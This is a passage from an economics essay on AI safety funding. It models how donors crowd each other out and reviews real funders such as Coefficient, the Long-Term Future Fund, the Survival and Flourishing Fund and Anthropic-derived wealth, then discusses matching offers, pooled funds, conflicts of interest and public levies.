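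As in the laboratory, the model is nearly right about where the money comes from but wrong about how many people give. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, with grants dating back to 2007. Most of them would give nothing if they were pure altruists with similar tastes. In the 2026 table, one couple accounts for over half of the money. Among the American charities in the Fundraising Effectiveness Project, the top 0.3 percent of donors together provided that large a share.

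Small donors are losing some of the funds that served them. Longview is closing its public fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000, distributed about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and the new Transformative AI Fund replaced it. The old fund's managers attributed the closure partly to institutional difficulties with certain kinds of grants, so we cannot take it as evidence that small donors were free riding.

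Other grantmakers seek larger donors. Coefficient looks for people who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview's private funds accept donors who give over $100,000, and it offers personal advice to those who can give at least $1 million a year. These minimums make sense if each donor takes up staff time, as in the theory of costly fundraising. Grantmakers' staff will rarely contact someone willing to give $690 when they could spend the same hour with someone willing to give $1 million.

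Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund still accept smaller gifts, and a modest sum can matter to a new organization. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a $143,000 grant that launched a research group called Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Manifund chose this example while raising money, so it is not typical of small grants, but it shows that early money can pay for work that a large grantmaker is not yet ready to fund.

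## What happens when a large AI safety funder arrives or leaves

A large new funder adds less to total funding than it gives, because other donors respond by giving less. If it later leaves, those donors have a reason to start giving again, so total funding should fall by less than the amount it gave.

Suppose a newcomer with 200 joins Ana (100), Ben (80) and Cleo (30), all with a = 1/2. The newcomer gives 100. Ana and Ben stop giving, so the total rises from 60 to 100, not to 160. The next table varies the newcomer's wealth. (The calculations for invented people, and those that apply the model to real funders, are again illustrations.)

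| Newcomer's wealth | Newcomer's gift | Ana's gift | Ben's gift | Public good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| 150 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 83.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

A newcomer with 100 gives 30 but adds only 10 to the total, because Ana and Ben each cut their gifts by 10. Once both have stopped giving, they have nothing left to cut, so any further money from the newcomer adds its full amount to the total. For example, a newcomer with 300 gives 50 more than one with 200, and the total is 50 higher.

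Ana and Ben benefit from the newcomer's arrival. Ana keeps all of her 100 and enjoys 100 of the public good, so she is as well off as the newcomer, who started with 200.

If that newcomer leaves, Ana and Ben go back to giving 40 and 20, and the total returns to 60. In the model, this happens at once. If they needed a year to notice the gap, find projects and free up money, the public good would get nothing that year, although it got 60 before the newcomer came. A research organization might have to lay off its staff in the meantime, and it may not be able to rehire them when the money returns.

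Donors who enjoy giving for its own sake cut their gifts less when a new funder arrives. With the warm-glow preferences used earlier, a newcomer with 200 gives about 93, and the other three donors cut their combined gifts from about 75 to 42. The total rises from about 75 to 136, an increase equal to nearly two-thirds of the newcomer's gift, compared with 40 percent in the basic model.

### Two funders that left

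Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. It supported work on AI safety, pandemics and other risks to humanity's long-term future, and reported about $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

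The $132 million is not the amount AI safety lost, because much of it was for other causes and part had already reached the recipients. But the bankruptcy estate later recovered money from some recipients. The model does not allow for this, since its donors can stop giving but cannot take back past gifts.

The model predicts that the remaining donors would have given more. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from people who had lost their grants. But it also paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective to be, since more projects were now competing for its money.

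Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also become poorer. His fortune came largely from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and those shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022. If Ana and Ben had each lost half their wealth by the time the newcomer left, they would supply only 30 between them, not 60. The pause is therefore no evidence against crowding out, but it shows that other donors replace little of the lost funding when their own wealth falls at the same time.

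The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 for nearly the opposite reason. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, few others made AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, but several grantmakers have since set up large programmes. Its managers had found other work that seemed more valuable, and some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund.

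The fund still had about $3.7 million, roughly three times what it had given in 2025, so a lack of money does not explain its closing. The arrival of other funders may instead have led its managers to give it less of their time. Even that is uncertain, because several of the managers went on to make grants part-time elsewhere.

About $2.8 million of the balance went to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund. Other funders were already making small grants on a larger scale than the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund reports that BlueDot had given $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of it that year, well above the Long-Term Future Fund's usual annual total.

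For people seeking a first grant, the closure may therefore have changed the source of funding more than the amount. It may also have increased the field's reliance on its largest funder. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, according to its chief executive, and more than a third of that is Coefficient's three-year grant.

### Two funders that arrived

Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, in which the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). When Moskovitz joined him in the main round of 2026, Tallinn's share was $34.10 million, almost the same as in 2025. That share alone exceeded the $14 million to $28 million the fund had expected to distribute in the round.

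A pure altruist with a = 0.9 cuts their gift by 10 cents for each extra dollar that others give. On that basis, Moskovitz's $29 million would have reduced Tallinn's contribution by about $3 million. Expected gifts from everyone other than Tallinn rose by more than $1.2 billion in 2026, which by the same rule would have ended his giving unless his own budget had grown. He instead gave more that year, since he also promised money to Lightcone Commons.

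Tallinn's steady giving is hard to explain by pure altruism, but it is a poor test of how donors respond to a new funder. Moskovitz was already the largest donor in the field, and he might otherwise have given the same $29 million through Coefficient. In that case, Tallinn had no new money to respond to, only a change in who recommended the grants.

The larger round was hard to run. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that organizes it, said the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and angered some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended received no money through the round.

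The OpenAI Foundation's entry is harder to assess because it has not published its AI resilience grants. Across all its programmes, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a September report in Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements, so the money may reach recipients much later.

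Other funders did not cut back in the meantime, but rapid progress in AI gave them a reason to give more, which would hide any crowding out. The foundation's grants may also have been too uncertain for others to rely on.

The OpenAI Foundation's arrival has had a clearer effect on staff. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had neither named a successor nor announced the results of two funding rounds due that summer. The delay may have had other causes, but a new funder can slow an existing one by hiring an experienced grantmaker from it, even if no donor gives less.

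### Giving more before others arrive

The basic model has only one period, so it cannot show how donors respond to a newcomer they expect later. Suppose Ana is the only donor and has set aside 40 to give over two years, 20 in each. If she learns that someone else will give 30 in the second year, she can give 35 in the first year and 5 in the second, which brings total funding to 35 in both years. Expecting the newcomer leads her to move 15 of her giving from the second year to the first.

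Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, are doing something similar in global health. They have promised an extra $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 to projects recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities that help the world's poorest people. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that they expect to give much more in the coming years, and expect others to do the same. They want to act before saving a life costs more because more funders support similar programmes, and to give charities time to hire and expand.

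*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for a similar surge in AI safety. It says organizations able to use large sums are scarcer than money, and that new ones usually start with small grants. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone tries an idea, but many large funders do not make grants that small.

The strategy depends on the later donors giving. An organization that has doubled its staff in expectation of new money is at greater risk if the money goes elsewhere. Even if the money comes, Ana would have only 5 left to give in the second year, so most of that year's supply would depend on the newcomer.

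### What Anthropic's founders and staff may give

The largest expected source of new AI safety funding is people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

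At that valuation, the company's pledge is worth $75 billion, and the founders' promise adds $12 billion for every 1 percent of Anthropic they own. If the share price halves, so do these figures. They also cover every cause the donors choose, not just AI safety. If the company's $75 billion paid out 5 percent a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $375 million a year, about a fifth of what Manifund's 13 grantmakers expect to give in 2026.

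Employees of AI companies may also give large sums. *Closing the LTFF* describes other funders as interested in how to spend billions of dollars from these employees. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. She expects AI wealth to add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend, and much of the early money to fund efforts to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

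Large donors can find it hard to give money away as quickly as they intend. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion more. The couple want to give nearly all of it away as fast as they can, but in the 2025 financial year they gave a little over $600 million, or about 3 percent of the total. At that rate, $370 billion would lead to about $11 billion in giving a year. The $2 billion expected from Coefficient in 2026 is closer to 10 percent of the couple's assets, and giving at that rate would bring the yearly amount near Ransohoff's lower estimate.

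How fast a donor spends also affects whether they give to AI safety at all. If total giving is $1.85 billion, a pure altruist with a = 0.65, the value implied by Coefficient's plans for 2026, gives only if their annual budget exceeds about $1 billion. Such a donor with $12 billion who spends 5 percent a year has a budget of $600 million and would give nothing to AI safety. If they spent the money over ten years instead, their budget would be $1.2 billion a year and they would contribute.

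### Whether new money would broaden the field

With a = 0.65 and a budget of $2 billion, Coefficient would cut its AI safety giving by 35 cents for each extra dollar from others:

| Given by everyone else | Given by Coefficient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0.85 billion (2026 plans) | $1.00 billion | $1.85 billion |
| $1.85 billion | $0.65 billion | $2.50 billion |
| $2.85 billion | $0.30 billion | $3.15 billion |
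| $3.71 billion | $0 | $3.71 billion |

Ransohoff's lower estimate is $37 billion a year. In this model, if a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be almost enough to make Coefficient stop giving. Total funding would double, but the new money would replace Coefficient as the field's main source.

Such a complete replacement is unlikely. As long as Coefficient is short of staff, it may have no reason to cut back. It may also come to care more about the cause if AI keeps advancing. But it has other uses for its money, such as its commitments to GiveWell.

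Funding would broaden if the new donors supported projects that Coefficient would not, just as donors to different causes do not displace one another in Chung's model. It would also broaden if several of them could each keep a large organization going when another withdrew. Having many donors does not guarantee this, because a hundred people who each gave 1 percent of an organization's budget could not easily replace a funder that had been giving half.

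If new donors took over existing donors' grants and those donors moved on to other causes, total funding for AI safety would not rise. A research group might have a new funder but no more money, and no more funders to turn to if the grant ended.

New donors may also rely on the same grantmaker. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Many more people could then be supplying the money while the same staff still chose the grants.

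### Ties to AI companies

The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. Anthropic itself has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. If confidence in AI companies collapsed, all these sources of funding could shrink together.

When only one donor loses money, the others can make up part of the difference. If Ana alone loses half her wealth, Ben raises his gift from 20 to 36.7 and the total falls from 60 to 43.3. If both own shares in the same AI company and lose half their wealth, each gives less and the total falls to 30. Donors can reduce the risk of losing money at the same time by selling their AI shares early and holding other assets.

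Selling the shares would also reduce conflicts of interest. A foundation that still owns Anthropic shares gains money when Anthropic does well and loses money if research it has funded leads to expensive regulation. It may still be fair, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it turned down a project critical of Anthropic for a good reason.

Moskovitz and Tuna have faced this problem. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India reports that the stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Earlier that year, the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. They own no part of OpenAI. Any large return will go to philanthropy, so they no longer stand to gain personally, but the amount they can give away still depends partly on Anthropic's success.

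Coefficient's October 2026 policy of donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies goes further. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the charity will receive the shares immediately but expects no cash from them for some time. Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

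Because the shares go to a malaria charity, neither Coefficient's staff nor its budget for AI grants benefits if the companies succeed. But the policy covers only shares that Coefficient acquires through its own investments, so there would still be a conflict of interest if Anthropic's founders became major donors to Coefficient while holding most of their wealth in Anthropic.

Conflicts of interest can come from friendships and working relationships as well as from shares. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on money from the Long-Term Future Fund because some people worked for both. A commenter on the announcement replied that bias in choosing recipients matters more than fees. In such a small field, many applicants will be friends or former colleagues of their evaluators, and this will remain true if new donors rely on the same evaluators.

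### One dominant funder or several

Suppose a donor could either double the size of Coefficient or create a second organization just as large. In the basic model, these are equivalent because only total funding matters. In practice, the second option would give applicants another funder to apply to.

When a single funder pays for most of an organization's work, one programme officer's decision can determine whether the organization survives. Its managers may start to ask what the funder would think before they choose a strategy. The funder also influences which problems the whole field studies, so if its staff overlook something important, there may be nobody to correct them. If the funder collapses or suffers a scandal, everyone who depends on it is in trouble at once. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months when it failed, whereas Coefficient has supported some organizations for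 years.

A single funder is also unlikely to be good at making grants of every size. Evaluating a $100 million proposal takes a different amount of time and a different attitude to failure than evaluating a $100,000 one. Separate funders could specialize, with some backing new projects and others taking over funding for those that work.

These arguments appeared in a July 2026 essay by an adviser to wealthy donors who also manages a fund and acknowledged that he could profit if donors took his advice. His interest is a reason to check his claims, though the dependence is easy to confirm from the funding figures. Coefficient has an interest too, because it wants new donors to work with it and would gain influence if they took the opposite advice.

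Even so, Coefficient has argued for more funders. It says it can usually point outside donors to AI safety projects that it considers two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the least cost-effective ones Good Ventures is willing to make. One possible reason is that some organizations need money from elsewhere to remain independent. If an outside donor gives $1 to a project twice as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the field gains even if Good Ventures then gives $1 less.

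Coefficient has been recruiting such donors. Berger told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organization changed its name from Open Philanthropy to signal its growing work with them. More donors would not create a second organization that could overrule Coefficient's judgement.

The main practical objection is that experienced grantmakers are scarce. New funders may hire them from existing funders, as the OpenAI Foundation did, or make worse grants for several years while their staff learn. New funders that hire people with the same background and views as existing funders will share their blind spots. Separate funders also duplicate some of the work of checking applicants, and two may unknowingly pay for the same thing.

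More funders also make it more likely that someone will back a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the project, the chance that at least one approves it is about 14 percent with three funders and about 54 percent with fifteen. This matters in AI safety because research meant to reveal a danger can also teach people how to cause it.

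By the same arithmetic, a good project is less likely to be missed when there are several funders. If each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, three funders deciding independently will all reject it less than 3 percent of the time. Whether this benefit outweighs the greater chance of funding a bad project depends on how much damage a bad grant can do. Funders who think alike will make the same mistakes, so having more of them changes both chances by less.

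Funders can share warnings without giving one of them a veto over the rest. In 2026, the organizers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Manifund reports that the nine had no power to approve or block anything. Such advice does little to stop a determined donor, but it makes mistakes less likely. A handful of large funders could share warnings this way, but hundreds would struggle to.

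### Matching offers

More donors would reduce dependence on any one funder, but each would still have a reason to let the others pay. Matching offers address this directly because each dollar a donor gives adds more than a dollar of funding.

Faias and colleagues describe a 1994 result by the economist Hal Varian that two contributors can both gain if each subsidizes the other's gifts. If they set the subsidies at the best level, they reach the efficient Lindahl equilibrium. Liu found in 2019 that small matching grants always make everyone better off if everyone contributes, and may do so even when some people give nothing.

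Suppose Ana and Ben each promise to add 0.5 for every unit the other gives. A gift of 1 now adds 1.5 to the public good, so each wants to give more. The public good rises from 60 to 77.1, while Ana and Ben each keep 51.4 for private consumption instead of 60. Both gain, because private consumption multiplied by the public good rises from 3,600 to 3,967 for each of them, and Cleo gains too, although she pays nothing.

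A match is the kind of change Warr recommended for poor relief, because donors have no reason to offset it as they would a transfer or a tax.

Tallinn's conditional money for the laboratory-inspection prize works similarly, though only he offers a match. He will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to $5 million, so each dollar they give adds $1.50 to the prize until he reaches that limit.

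A match works only if the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If Tallinn intended to give the extra $5 million anyway, other donors' gifts would not bring in any of it, and donors who realized this would have no extra reason to give. The offer is more believable when the donor has other good uses for the money and has refused to pay when earlier matches fell short.

### Pooled funds

Combining gifts in one fund does not stop free riding in the basic model, because Ana and Ben would still choose how much to put in and each would rely on the other. But *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that a fund's specialists hear about projects most individuals would miss and can spread the cost of checks and payments across many grants. If this makes each dollar achieve more, it affects a donor's incentives in the same way as a lower price.

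Lightcone Commons adds a rule that does address free riding. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much money each has brought to the round, so none of them can wait for the others to pay the whole bill. If one funder has brought 30 and another 10, they pay 3 and 1 towards a project that costs 4. A donor can still free ride by bringing less money to the round.

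Small donors now have a harder time finding a fund they can trust. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to this successor, because the team and remit are new. It has also removed Longview's public fund from its platform. It still considers pooled funds generally the best way for donors to support work on catastrophic risks, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, but it does not yet recommend the new fund.

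### Levies and public funding

A government could instead fund safety research with a levy on AI companies. A levy on companies that give nothing has the same effect as any other tax on non-contributors. If it raised 30 from someone outside the original group, Ana and Ben would each cut their gifts by 10, and the public good would rise from 60 to 70. In the model scaled to AI safety, Coefficient would stop giving once the levy and other donors together supplied about $3.7 billion.

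Companies that already fund safety research could cut their own spending to offset the levy, but they would keep paying for work that improves their products. Where they did cut spending, the levy would change who controls the money. If an independent public body awarded the grants, a company could not cut off a laboratory that criticized its systems. Revenue would still depend on the AI industry, though a charge on sales would probably be steadier than gifts of shares.

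General taxation would also remove that dependence, but it is slower, which is part of Berger's case for philanthropy. Public agencies may also avoid research that criticizes their own use of AI, so private donors would still have projects to support.

If public money did drive most donors away, the field would depend on the government as it now depends on Coefficient. A new administration could cut the programme within a year, while donors who had moved on to other causes would need time to hire grantmakers and find projects again.
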